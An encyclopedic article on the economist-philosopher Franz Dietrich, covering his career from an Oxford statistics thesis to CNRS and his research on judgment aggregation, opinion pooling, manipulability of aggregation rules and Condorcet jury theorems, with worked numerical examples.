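# Franz Dietrich: career, collaborators and research in economics and philosophy

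## Who is Franz Dietrich, and how did he come to work between economics and philosophy?

Franz Dietrich is a mathematician by training who works on the theory of individual and group decisions. He is a *directeur de recherche* (research director) at the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), the French national research centre, and a professor at the Paris School of Economics. In his own career summary, *Franz Dietrich*, he separates questions about individuals from questions about groups. On individuals, he studies how reasons shape choices, how preferences change and how to decide when one is unsure which values are right; he has also written on preventing terrorism. On groups, he studies how to combine members' judgments or probabilities into one collective view, and he also works on welfare economics. The publications listed on Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *M.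 Franz Dietrich* include papers in the *Journal of Economic Theory* and in philosophy journals such as *Mind* and *Noûs*.

Dietrich's title, *directeur de recherche*, is the higher of the two ranks open to permanent CNRS researchers (the lower is *chargé de recherche*). It corresponds roughly to a full professorship without the duty to teach and, despite its name, does not put its holder in charge of a laboratory. The Paris School of Economics' page *Franz Dietrich* translates the title as "Senior Researcher". Dietrich's laboratory is the Centre d'Economie de la Sorbonne, which CNRS runs jointly with the university Paris 1.

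His work on groups belongs to social choice theory, the study of rules that turn the preferences, judgments or votes of individuals into a collective decision. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow published the field's best-known result, which is that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet all of the following demands. The rule must turn individual rankings into a single ranking for the group, whatever rankings people hold. If everyone ranks option A above option B, the group must do so too. The group's ranking of A against B must depend only on how its members rank those two. There must also be no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's.

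Pairwise majority voting respects unanimity, compares two options at a time and has no dictator, but it does not always produce a group ranking. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. In much of his work on groups, Dietrich asks whether similar impossibilities arise when the group combines something other than rankings.

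### A thesis on the Dickey–Fuller distributions

Before he worked between economics and philosophy, Dietrich took an Oxford D.Phil. under the econometrician Bent Nielsen, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Franz K. Dietrich*. His thesis was *Closed Analytical Forms and Numerical Approximation of Dickey-Fuller Probability Distributions*, which the project classes under statistics.

The Dickey–Fuller test is a tool for data that arrive over time, such as a country's output or its unemployment rate. In the simplest model each value equals the previous value multiplied by a number ρ, plus a random shock:

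Y(t) = ρ·Y(t−1) + ε(t)

If ρ lies between −1 and 1, the effect of any one shock dies away. If ρ equals 1, the series is a random walk, which has a unit root, and every shock has a permanent effect. Economists need to tell these cases apart to know whether a recession permanently affects output. The statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller devised a test of the hypothesis that ρ equals 1, and Hitomi, Jin and colleagues (2022) describe such tests as widely used in empirical economics.

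The test looks like ordinary regression. One estimates ρ, subtracts 1 and divides by the standard error, which gives a t-ratio, and a strongly negative t-ratio counts against the random walk. The difficulty is to say how negative is negative enough. In an ordinary regression with plenty of data the t-ratio follows the normal curve, and a 5% test would reject below about −1.65. For a random walk it does not. As the sample grows, the t-ratio approaches a different random quantity,

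½(B(1)² − 1) / √(∫₀¹ B(r)² dr)

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of a random walk. The numerator is negative whenever B(1) falls between −1 and 1, which happens about 68% of the time, so the statistic leans to the left even when the hypothesis is true. The correct 5% cut-off is about −1.95. A researcher who used −1.65 would reject a true random walk nearly twice as often as intended.

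That expression identifies the limit but does not give the probability that it falls below −1.95 or any other number. One solution is to estimate the cut-offs numerically, as Dickey and Fuller (1981) did for a related test in *Likelihood Ratio Statistics for Autoregressive Time Series with a Unit Root*. Another is to find a formula for the distribution function. Dietrich (2001) gave a new one in *The limiting distribution of the t-ratio for the unit root test*, as an alternative to the formula Karim Abadir had published in 1995. Both formulas consist of two nested infinite sums and contain no integrals. They hold only for negative values, but those are the values used in a test that rejects on the left.

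Dietrich proved inequalities from which users can work out how many terms of the formula's infinite sums they need. The outer sum converges so fast that its first term usually suffices. In his version, the terms of the inner sum alternate in sign and shrink towards zero (the Leibniz property), so the error from stopping is never larger than the first term left out. He also derived the density and an approximation for the far left tail. These results describe the limit for long series. Hitomi and colleagues found that the starting value still matters in short series, and that ignoring it makes the test less able to detect that a series is not a random walk.

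This is statistics because its subject is the distribution of a test statistic, and econometrics because economists run the test. It is not about how people should make decisions.

The Genealogy Project dates the degree to 2002, while Dietrich's own summary lists a PhD in mathematics from Oxford in 2003. The time between the examination and the formal award could explain the difference, but neither source confirms this. Neither lists a degree in economics or a second one in mathematics. On his Sorbonne page, Dietrich calls his research "as interdisciplinary as my background" but doesn't list what he studied. His documented training is therefore in mathematics, and his documented route into economics was through econometrics and, later, the posts he held.

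### Konstanz and the change of subject

From 2002 to 2005 Dietrich was a post-doctoral researcher at the University of Konstanz, in a group named Philosophy, Probability and Modelling. Luc Bovens recalls in *Interview* that he set up the group with an award from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation and directed it with another philosopher, Stephan Hartmann. Hartmann's curriculum vitae dates the directorship from September 2002 to August 2005 (Hartmann 2023). Bovens and his colleagues applied probability theory to philosophical and political questions, so a newcomer who knew probability but little philosophy could contribute from the start. They asked, for instance, whether coherent testimony deserves more belief, and how many votes each country should have in a federal assembly. Bovens had also worked with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz on which way of voting on a tenure case more often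 gets the answer right.

The earliest dated sign of the new subject comes from that same September. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, a draft dated 24 September 2002, Dietrich and List (2002) asked how far adding jurors can improve a verdict when all of them see the same evidence. One version gives Dietrich's address as the Konstanz group and List's as Nuffield College, Oxford. They presented the work at Konstanz that month and published it in the philosophy journal *Synthese* (Dietrich and List 2004).

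His co-author, Christian List, is a philosopher and political scientist who was a research fellow at Nuffield College from 2001 to 2003, so the two had probably overlapped in Oxford. Although the subject was new to Dietrich, he had used the same style of argument before. In the unit-root paper he works out what distribution the t-ratio approaches as the sample grows without limit, and in the jury paper he and List work out what the probability of a correct verdict approaches as the jury grows. The move from statistics to group decisions took little more than a year, from an econometrics article in 2001 to a jury model in September 2002, and overlapped with the end of his doctorate. LSE's list of his papers, which starts in 2004, contains nothing on time series.

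Dietrich then wrote a paper of his own in social choice theory, *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, which he presented in Nashville in 2003 and published in the journal *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2005. It deals with groups whose members disagree about how to vote as well as about what to choose. Voting on the voting method would only raise the same disagreement about how to hold that vote. Dietrich proposes that each person name the procedure he or she thinks right. The group then applies each of those procedures to its actual votes and adopts the option that the largest number of people's procedures produce.

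Suppose nine committee members must elect one of three candidates. Four think plurality voting is right, three favour the Borda count, which gives points for every place in a voter's ranking, and two favour a run-off, so no procedure has majority support. If plurality voting would elect Ann, while the Borda count and the run-off would both elect Ben, then five of the nine favour a procedure that elects Ben, and Dietrich calls electing Ben the legitimate decision. He derives this rule from a short list of axioms, much as the mathematician Kenneth May derived majority rule in 1952 for choices between two options.

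The argument rests on a premise Dietrich calls Procedural Autonomy, that the group's own views about procedure should settle how it decides. He presents this as an assumption, not a claim, and gives reasons to reject it, including that people may judge procedures badly. He also concedes that the rule is easy to manipulate, since anyone can say they believe in whichever procedure elects their favourite. The rule also ignores some of what people think, such as which procedure they consider the worst. By then his work had moved far from Dickey and Fuller, and the paper uses its functions, axioms and proofs to make an argument about legitimacy.

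### Maastricht, London, Norwich and Paris

Dietrich first joined an economics department in 2005, as an assistant professor at Maastricht University in the Netherlands. By then he was writing on judgment aggregation, the problem of combining people's yes-or-no judgments on logically connected propositions into one set of group judgments. The topic suited someone working between economics and philosophy. Grossi and Pigozzi (2014) explain in *Judgment Aggregation* that it originated in philosophy, while economists and political scientists had long been interested in aggregation problems generally. Maastricht's research portal lists his 2007 article *A generalised model of judgement aggregation* under Quantitative Economics. The Genealogy Project lists one doctoral student of his, Irem Bozbay, who graduated from Maastricht in 2012 and wrote papers with him and the Maastricht game theorist Hans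 Peters.

According to his summary, he held the Maastricht post until 2008 and was at the London School of Economics (LSE) from 2006, so he had both posts for about two years. The London post began with a New Career Development Fellowship, which the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity separate from Nuffield College, awarded jointly to List and Dietrich in 2005, according to Academia Europaea's *Christian List*. List had moved to LSE that year.

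From 2009 to 2011 Dietrich was a Ludwig Lachmann Fellow at LSE's Centre for Philosophy of Natural and Social Science. According to LSE's *Ludwig M. Lachmann Research Fellows*, the fellowship gives scholars up to three years to work on philosophical, foundational or conceptual aspects of economics. The money comes from an endowment in memory of Lachmann, a German economist of the Austrian School who had studied at LSE under Friedrich Hayek. Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher at HEC Paris who wrote with Dietrich on judgment aggregation, had held the same fellowship a decade earlier.

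In 2010 Dietrich and List shared the fifth Social Choice and Welfare Prize. According to the Society for Social Choice and Welfare's *SSCW Prize*, the prize honours distinguished young scholars in social choice theory and welfare economics, who may be no older than 40 on 1 January of the year of the society's international meeting. Winners receive a medal and give a 45-minute lecture. The society's *Program of the 10th International Meeting* (2010) lists the prize lecture for the morning of 24 July in Moscow. That year, a single issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* carried three of Dietrich's papers on aggregation, one with List, one with Mongin and one by himself.

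He became Professor of Economics at the University of East Anglia, in Norwich, in 2011 and held the chair until 2015, though his affiliation with the Centre d'Economie de la Sorbonne began in 2013. He has since written with Antonios Staras and the East Anglia economist Robert Sugden about how people reason from some attitudes to others.

List remains his most frequent co-author and appears on more than half of the 71 items in LSE's records, although these may overstate his share because LSE is List's old university. Kai Spiekermann, a political theorist at LSE, has worked with Dietrich since about 2010 on when majorities are likely to be right, and more recently on what social norms are. Dietrich and the economist Brian Jabarian developed a model of choice under uncertainty about values, which they first circulated in 2018.

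The bibliography at Philosophie.ch combines Franz Dietrich's work with that of Frank Dietrich, a political philosopher in Düsseldorf. Under "Dietrich, Franz", it lists Franz's papers on Condorcet and the two-envelope paradox beside Frank's German works on secession, national self-determination and migration, including the 2010 book *Sezession und Demokratie*. None of these German works appears on the LSE or Sorbonne lists.

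## What did he show about combining the judgments of a group?

Dietrich showed, mostly with List, that on many questions a group cannot combine its members' yes-or-no judgments one proposition at a time and stay consistent, unless one member decides everything. The starting point is the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes compensation. Under the law, compensation is due exactly when there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q).

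| | p: valid contract | q: contract broken | p and q: compensation due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent, but the court accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager devised the contract example and called the problem the doctrinal paradox.

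To find out whether some other method would do better, one needs a general notion of a method. An aggregation rule takes the judgments of all members on an agenda and returns one set of judgments for the group. Four conditions are usual:

- Universal domain: the rule gives an answer whatever judgments the members hold, provided each member is consistent and takes a side on every proposition.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are also consistent and complete.
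- Unanimity preservation: if all members accept a proposition, so does the group.
- Independence: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that same proposition.

Majority voting violates only one of the four conditions, collective rationality. Independence is the most disputed of the four. In a draft of *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and Mongin (2007) ask why a group's view on "a or b" should ignore what its members think of a and of b.

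List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved the first impossibility theorem in 2002. They assumed more than independence. The same pattern of votes must lead to the same result on every proposition (systematicity), and the result must not depend on which member holds which judgments (anonymity). No rule with a universal domain and collective rationality meets both conditions on an agenda like the judges'.

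### A model for many logics

List and Pettit used classical propositional logic, which represents "and", "or" and "not" well but "if" badly, because it makes "if a then b" true whenever a is false. *A generalised model of judgment aggregation* (Dietrich 2004, published 2007) gives an example in which a is "the birth rate is too low to guarantee long-term economic stability" and b is "more immigration is needed". In classical logic, anyone who thinks the birth rate is high enough must also accept that if it were too low, more immigration would be needed. Only four combinations of judgments on a, b and "if a then b" are consistent in that logic. If the conditional instead means that b holds in every possible world where a holds, seven combinations are consistent.

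Dietrich's solution was a model that doesn't assume a particular logic. It requires only propositions, their negations and an entailment relation with three properties. Every proposition entails itself, adding premises never cancels an entailment, and any consistent set of propositions (including the empty set) can be extended to a consistent set that contains each proposition or its negation. Most logics qualify, including those for "it is obligatory that" and for statements about "all" and "some". The theorems don't cover logics in which new information can undo a conclusion, so they leave out much everyday reasoning from incomplete evidence.

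### Arrow's theorem as a special case

The wider model can represent rankings as sets of judgments. A person who ranks x above y above z accepts "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "x is better than z", and rejects the three reverse statements. If transitivity is part of the logic, every strict ranking corresponds to exactly one consistent and complete set of judgments. A majority cycle is then a discursive dilemma, because the majority accepts three propositions that cannot all be true.

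Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, which also came out in a journal in 2007, proved that on a "strongly connected" agenda only dictatorships meet the four conditions above. To define this they use minimally inconsistent sets, which are inconsistent but become consistent if one drops any member. An agenda is strongly connected if:

- it contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions;
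- it contains a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when one negates some even number of its members;
- a chain of conditional entailments leads from any proposition to any other. Here p conditionally entails r if p entails r with the help of other agenda propositions that are consistent with p and also with "not r". (This applies to propositions that are neither logically true nor logically false.)

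Rankings of three or more options meet the condition. The judgments "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "z is better than x" are inconsistent together, although any two of them are compatible. Reversing the first two gives the consistent ranking z, y, x.

The proof uses winning coalitions. A coalition wins on a proposition if the group accepts that proposition whenever exactly the coalition's members do. Suppose coalition C wins on "x is better than y". Let its members rank the options x, y, z from best to worst, and let everyone else rank them y, z, x. The group accepts "x is better than y" because C wins on it, and "y is better than z" because everyone accepts it. The group must then also accept "x is better than z", which only C's members believe. By independence, C wins on that proposition too. Further steps of this kind show that C wins on every proposition in the agenda.

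If three voters have the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, voters 1 and 3 accept "x is better than y", and voters 1 and 2 accept "y is better than z". If both pairs of voters are winning coalitions, the group must accept "x is better than z", which only voter 1 believes. So voter 1, the overlap of the two pairs, is a winning coalition alone. Dietrich and List prove that the overlap of any two winning coalitions is also a winning coalition. In a finite group, this step can be repeated until all the winning coalitions have been overlapped. The result is never empty, because unanimity preservation prevents the group from accepting what nobody accepts. Whoever is left belongs to every winning coalition and is a dictator.

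Arrow's theorem for strict rankings follows immediately. For rankings with ties, the same argument gives only a slightly weaker version. The translation also represents a preference as a belief about what is better, although many philosophers regard preferences as closer to desires. Dietrich and List reply that one could read the propositions as "x is socially preferred to y" and suppose that members desire them to be true.

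The judges' agenda is not strongly connected. With q as a helper, p leads to "p and q", but no chain leads from "not p" to q. A rule without a dictator is therefore possible. The group accepts p, q or "p and q" only if all three judges accept it, and otherwise accepts its negation. The resulting judgments are always consistent, but any one judge can block a finding that the contract was valid. Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman, who described opinions as rows of yes-or-no answers, independently proved the same theorem. They also proved its converse, that for groups of three or more and finite agendas, some non-dictatorial rule meets the four conditions whenever the agenda is not strongly connected (leaving aside propositions that are true or false by logic alone).

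In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) find such connections in agendas where every proposition says that something must or may hold. They build an agenda from one proposition p by repeating "necessarily". The smallest case has four points on a ring and four judgments: that p holds at points 1 and 2, at 2 and 3, at 3 and 4, and at 4 and 1. Anyone who accepts the first and third judgments must accept the other two. Such connections are enough to force a dictatorship, but Nagai and Ono assume more than independence. Their rule must also treat acceptance and rejection alike. Without that assumption, the rule that accepts a judgment only when everyone does would be possible here too.

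### Mongin and the courts

A court can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on p and q and deriving the rest from the law. In the table, this grants compensation, whereas a direct vote on compensation denies it. The method keeps independence for the premisses but not for the conclusion. Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, examined how far this method helps. They hoped to interest legal scholars, who had paid little attention to the impossibility theorems and could object that these treat the issues in a case and its outcome alike. In their model, any part of the agenda may serve as premisses. A rule must satisfy independence on the premisses and preserve unanimity on the whole agenda.

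Majority voting on premises can lead a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose a legal claim requires three elements (a valid contract, a breach and a loss) and each of three judges rejects a different one. All three judges think the claim fails, but each element passes by two votes to one, so the court upholds the claim. This cannot happen with two elements, because if a majority accepts each one, at least one judge accepts both.

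Dietrich and Mongin's theorem applies the three parts of strong connectedness to the premisses. Some minimally inconsistent set must contain at least three premisses, some minimally inconsistent set must become consistent when one negates an even number of its premisses, and chains of conditional entailment must link all premisses to one another. These connections may involve propositions that are not premisses. For groups of at least three, the conditions hold exactly when every complete and consistent rule of the required kind makes one person dictator over the premisses. If the premisses settle every other question, that person is dictator over those questions too. If the court may leave questions open but must accept whatever follows from its judgments, the result is an oligarchy, in which the court accepts a premiss exactly when all members of a fixed set do.

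Dietrich and Mongin argue that a legal doctrine is not a classical conditional, because it concerns what would be owed if certain facts held. If a court's premisses are facts, reasons and conditionals of this sort, they are no longer linked in chains, and non-dictatorial rules exist. But the other two conditions are easy to meet, and they rule out any non-dictatorial rule that applies one standard to all premisses, including majority voting on each. A court could treat yes and no differently, for instance by finding an element proven only if all judges agree, but then a single judge could defeat any claim.

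### Ways out and what they cost

Quota rules raise the number of votes that a proposition needs. If no minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has more than three propositions, requiring more than two thirds of the votes guarantees consistency. For the group to accept three inconsistent propositions, at least one member would have to accept all three and so be inconsistent too. But a higher threshold can leave questions undecided. In the judges' table nothing gets more than two votes out of three, so the court decides nothing. The group may also fail to draw obvious conclusions. If 70 of 100 members accept p, 70 accept q and 40 accept both, the group accepts p and q separately but takes no view on "p and q". In *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, Dietrich and List show that if the group must accept whatever follows from its judgments, only oligarchies satisfy conditions like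 those of the dictatorship theorem.

One can also give up universal domain. Dietrich and List showed in 2010 that majority judgments are consistent if the propositions and their negations can be arranged from left to right so that each member accepts one unbroken stretch of them. In an odd-numbered group, the majority judgments then also match those of a median member. But no voting rule can make the members' opinions fit such an arrangement, and the three judges' opinions do not fit one.

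Scoring rules, which Dietrich extended from elections to judgments, do not satisfy independence. In the simplest version, a consistent set of judgments gets one point each time one of its judgments matches a member's judgment on the same proposition, and the set with the most points wins. For the three judges, "yes, yes, yes" and the sets held by judges 2 and 3 all get five points, so the rule needs a tie-break. If there were seven judges, with three holding "yes, yes, yes" and two holding each of the other sets, "yes, yes, yes" would win by 13 points to 11, and the court would award compensation although four of the seven judges opposed it.

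### Groups that learn

These results concern a group's judgments at one moment, but Dietrich and List (2024), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, ask what happens when all members learn that some proposition is true. The group could let its members revise their judgments and then vote again, or it could revise its old collective judgments directly. An aggregation rule is dynamically rational if both methods produce the same collective judgments.

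Their example has three propositions: atmospheric carbon dioxide is above 407 parts per million (p); if it is, the Arctic ice shield will melt by 2050 (if p then q); and the ice shield will melt by 2050 (q). Members change as few judgments as possible, and when two options change equally few, they keep their judgment on the conditional.

| | Before learning p (p, if p then q, q) | After learning p (p, if p then q, q) |
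| --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | no, no, yes | yes, no, yes |
| Person 2 | no, yes, no | yes, yes, yes |
| Person 3 | no, no, no | yes, no, no |
| Majority | no, no, no | yes, no, yes |

If the group revises its earlier majority judgments directly, it changes only its view of p and still denies that the ice will melt. If the members revise their own judgments first, the majority says the ice will melt, because Person 2 accepts the conditional and so must accept q after learning p. The group rejected the conditional, so learning p does not require it to accept q.

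The theorem applies to every agenda with a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. On such an agenda, no rule is dynamically rational if it satisfies universal domain and systematicity, does not always return the same answer, does not drop an accepted proposition when that proposition gains support, and is not an oligarchy. This holds when revision incorporates what one learns, changes nothing if one already believed it, and keeps consistent and complete judgments consistent and complete. The proof does not assume that the group's judgments are consistent, so allowing inconsistency would not avoid the result.

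Premise-based rules avoid this problem, provided that both the members and the group first revise their views on the premises and then derive their other judgments from them. The drawback is that a group that learns a conclusion is true may still reject it, because its views on the premises do not support it. Dietrich and List leave open how serious this drawback is.

### From yes and no to probabilities

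Members can also report how likely they think each proposition is. If every "yes" in the judges' table is replaced by 1 and every "no" by 0, averaging gives p and q a probability of 2/3 each and "p and q" a probability of 1/3, which is coherent. Averaging, with or without weights, is called linear opinion pooling. Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that it is the only way to satisfy independence and preserve unanimity when there are more than two possible worlds. These conditions therefore allow every member to influence the result, although for yes-or-no judgments they allow only dictatorships.

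Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give practical reasons for independence. A panel can deal with one event at a time, and nobody can shift the panel's view of one event by adding others to the agenda. But linear pooling must give each member the same weight on every event, so it cannot give experts more weight in their own fields. It also handles evidence badly compared with geometric pooling.

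If one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, the linear average is 0.70. The geometric average is calculated by taking the square root of the product of the two probabilities, which gives 0.67 for rain and 0.22 for no rain, and then rescaling these results to add up to 1, which gives rain 0.75. If both forecasters then see evidence that is three times as likely on a dry day as on a wet one, their probabilities fall to 0.75 and 0.25 by Bayes' rule, and both methods give 0.50. If the group instead updates its original pooled probability, the geometric 0.75 also becomes 0.50, but the linear 0.70 becomes about 0.44. Geometric pooling has the dynamic rationality that linear pooling lacks. However, it violates independence when there are more than two possible worlds, and if any member gives a world zero probability, the group must too.

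Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way of using evidence. For using evidence, they favour geometric pooling when members share their information, and multiplying the probabilities when each has private information. Elkin and Pettigrew's survey *Opinion Pooling* (2025) also compares linear and multiplicative methods, including geometric pooling, and adds pooling through imprecise probabilities.

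### Why every sensible rule can be manipulated

Probabilities do not remove the problem of strategic voting. If the forecaster who believes 0.5 reports 0.1, the linear average drops from 0.70 to 0.50, exactly what that forecaster believes. Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, call a rule manipulable if some member can ever move the group's probability for a proposition towards his or her own by misreporting. They proved that once the agenda goes beyond one proposition and its negation, any rule that is not manipulable is either a dictatorship or sometimes overrules a unanimous group. (They take the agenda to include all combinations of its propositions with "and", "or" and "not".)

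The proof uses the 1980s theorem. A rule that nobody can manipulate must satisfy independence, so if it also preserves unanimity, the theorem implies that it must be a weighted average. To prevent manipulation, the rule must also leave the group's figure unchanged when a dissenting member adopts that figure. The only weighted averages that do this give one person all the weight. With a simple average, if the forecaster at 0.5 moves to the group's 0.70, the group's figure rises to 0.80.

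With a single proposition and an odd number of members, the group can use the median, because members can't move it closer to their own view by exaggerating. With several propositions, the discursive dilemma arises again. In the table, the median probability is 1 for p, 1 for q and 0 for "p and q". A group can take medians on a few premisses, treat these as probabilistically independent and calculate the other probabilities from them. This protects the premisses from exaggeration, but not the conclusions.

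Dietrich and List's definition covers opportunities to influence the result by lying, whether or not members have a motive to use them. To use one, a member must know roughly what the others will report, work out a useful lie and be willing to tell it. If members discuss the question before voting, lying can damage their reputations, and some people want to state their real opinion.

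## When does he think a majority can be trusted to be right?

Dietrich thinks that a large majority is usually more reliable than a small one, but that no group becomes infallible just by growing. Reliability is different from consistency, since a court's judgments can be consistent but all false. Dietrich studies reliability through jury theorems, which state conditions under which majority decisions become more reliable as the group grows. The theorems assume that one of two answers is correct, regardless of how people vote.

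The French mathematician Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. It has two assumptions:

- Independence: for someone who already knows the correct answer, learning that some voters got it right gives no information about whether the others did.
- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of judging correctly, and p is above one half whichever answer is correct.

If the number of voters n is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

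P(n) = Σ C(n,k) · pᵏ · (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n+1)/2 to n

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Suppose p is 0.6. With three voters, the probability that all are right is 0.216 and the probability that exactly two are right is 0.432, which makes 0.648 in total. With 101 voters it is about 0.98. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles near 60%, so P(n) approaches 1.

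In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that if each voter has a 0.51 probability of being right, a majority of 100,000 voters is right with probability 0.99999999987. A modern electorate would then almost never get a yes-or-no question of fact wrong, even if its voters were barely more reliable than a coin toss. Dietrich and Spiekermann take this as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions behind the calculation.

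### Why the two assumptions clash

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that each assumption has a good defence, but that the two defences rely on different notions of probability. If an innocent defendant confesses in court to protect the real murderer, every judge hears the confession, so they will probably all be wrong. In trials in general, if 99 out of 100 judges got a case wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, and the hundredth judge is probably wrong too. Independence therefore fails, even if no judge sees another's ballot.

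One can restore independence by considering a single trial and holding fixed everything that influences more than one vote, including the evidence, the judges' discussion and the temperature of the room. Only private influences then vary, such as how well each judge slept. But competence must now hold in this particular trial, and it doesn't in the trial with the false confession. Nobody can tell whether a trial is like that without knowing whether the defendant is guilty, which is what the court is trying to find out.

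Competence is easy to defend when the question varies from trial to trial, because misleading cases are the exception and a judge who noticed being wrong more often than right could start voting the other way. But independence is plausible when the question is fixed, and Condorcet's theorem needs both assumptions at once.

Dietrich and List had already made part of this argument in their jury model. They said that jurors' votes are linked because all the jurors see the same evidence. A larger jury may interpret that evidence better, but it cannot correct misleading evidence.

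Dietrich found it plausible that majorities in larger groups are more likely to be right, and asked for theorems that derive this from assumptions one can justify. He also found it plausible that the majority in a very large group is almost certain to be right, if "correct" means "best supported by all the evidence the voters have between them". In that sense, an acquittal for lack of evidence is correct even if the defendant committed the crime.

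### The repair with Spiekermann

Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann published two papers in 2013 that supply such a theorem. In *Independent Opinions?*, they ask what it means for opinions to be independent. They draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and use the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that things that do not influence one another are independent once all their common causes are held fixed.

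Jurors' opinions are rarely independent unless certain facts are held fixed, because the defendant's guilt or innocence affects all of them. Condorcet's version holds only the correct answer fixed, which fails if, say, sunny weather makes every juror more lenient. One can instead hold all common causes of their opinions fixed, but this can still be too little for a jury theorem, which is about whether votes are correct. Suppose people in central London guess from the weather outside whether the streets are wet in Windsor. The weather affects both their guesses and the streets, but the streets do not affect the guesses. The correct answer is therefore not a common cause, and one must hold it fixed as well.

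The paper on epistemic democracy therefore counts the correct answer and all common causes as parts of the question that voters face. Its new independence assumption is that, given the question in this rich sense, one voter's being right gives no information about another's. (Spiekermann notes there that the formal results are Dietrich's work.)

With this assumption, being competent on average is no longer enough. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with competence 0.99, and half are slightly misleading, with competence 0.49. A single voter is right 74% of the time. The majority of a huge group is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right only about half the time. With 10,001 voters, the majority is right about 51% of the time.

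Dietrich and Spiekermann rule out such cases by requiring that competence "tends to exceed" one half, meaning that for every distance d, a question with competence ½ + d is at least as likely as one with competence ½ − d. They also assume that all voters are equally competent on any given question. Under these conditions, larger groups are at least as reliable as smaller ones, and strictly more reliable except in a few degenerate cases. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the question is easy (competence above one half) plus half the probability that competence is exactly one half.

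Suppose competence is 0.6 on 80% of questions and 0.4 on the other 20%. This meets the definition, because 0.6 and 0.4 are equally far from one half and 0.6 is more common. The earlier example does not meet it, because competence there is often 0.49 and never 0.51.

| Voters | Accuracy when competence is 0.6 | Accuracy when competence is 0.4 | Accuracy overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
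| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.589 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

Adding voters raises the chance of a correct majority on easy questions by exactly as much as it lowers that chance on hard ones. Because easy questions are four times as common, a larger group is more likely to be right overall, but it is also more likely to be wrong on any given hard question.

This changes how much one should trust a vote. Suppose both answers seemed equally likely before the vote, hard questions are equally common whichever answer is correct, and 61 of 101 people vote yes. If competence were 0.6 on every question, as Condorcet's theorem allows, one could be more than 99.9% sure that yes is correct. In the example, one can be only about 80% sure, and a 60% majority among a million voters would not raise that figure.

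Krishna Ladha had proved a related theorem in 1993, showing that a majority does at least as well as a single voter when an observer cannot tell the voters apart. The new theorem covers more patterns of difficulty and compares groups of any size.

### Does it help to talk first?

Discussion poses a problem for Condorcet's theorem because it can make voters better informed but their votes less independent, and the theorem does not show which effect is larger. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule complained that without a general account of when discussion undermines independence, nobody could tell whether the theorem was an important tool or "a minor curiosity". Dietrich and Spiekermann offer their causal diagrams as such an account.

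The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that accepting someone's argument is different from copying their vote, so discussion need not destroy independence. Dietrich and his co-author accept this difference but reply that a persuasive speech is still a common cause of many votes. Waldron's point therefore supports their independence assumption but not Condorcet's. The philosopher David Estlund pointed out that Condorcet's independence can survive if different influences cancel out. Dietrich and his co-author think this is possible but extremely rare. Once the discussion counts as part of the question, its value depends on whether it makes voters more competent.

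In *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* (2024; journal issue 2025), Dietrich and Spiekermann model how discussion might affect whether a majority is right. Each piece of evidence, which can be a fact, an argument or a personal perspective, has a numerical value. Positive values support the first option, negative values support the second, and values further from zero give stronger support. The values follow a bell curve centred on +1 if the first option is correct and on −1 if the second is. Each person adds up the values of their evidence and votes for the option the total supports, which is the best use anyone can make of that evidence in the model. In a discussion, people share each piece of their evidence with some probability, and those who lack a shared piece absorb it with some probability.

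Voting without discussion can waste evidence in three ways:

- Evidence that many people have counts too much, because it affects many votes.
- People with strong evidence have no more votes than people with weak evidence.
- Two arguments may be informative only in combination, and perhaps nobody knows both.

Suppose three voters each have one piece of evidence that the others lack, and each piece points the right way 60% of the time. Without discussion, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, as in Condorcet's theorem. If the voters share and absorb all the evidence, this rises to 67.0%. But if only the first voter's evidence reaches the others, it is about 63.5%. This is lower than without discussion, even though two of the voters are better informed, because the same piece of evidence affects all three votes.

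Dietrich and Spiekermann identify four kinds of case in which discussion can lower the majority's accuracy, always because widespread evidence counts too much:

- people start with evidence that nobody else has;
- they share very badly but absorb very well;
- some evidence is far easier to share than the rest;
- some evidence is far easier to absorb than the rest.

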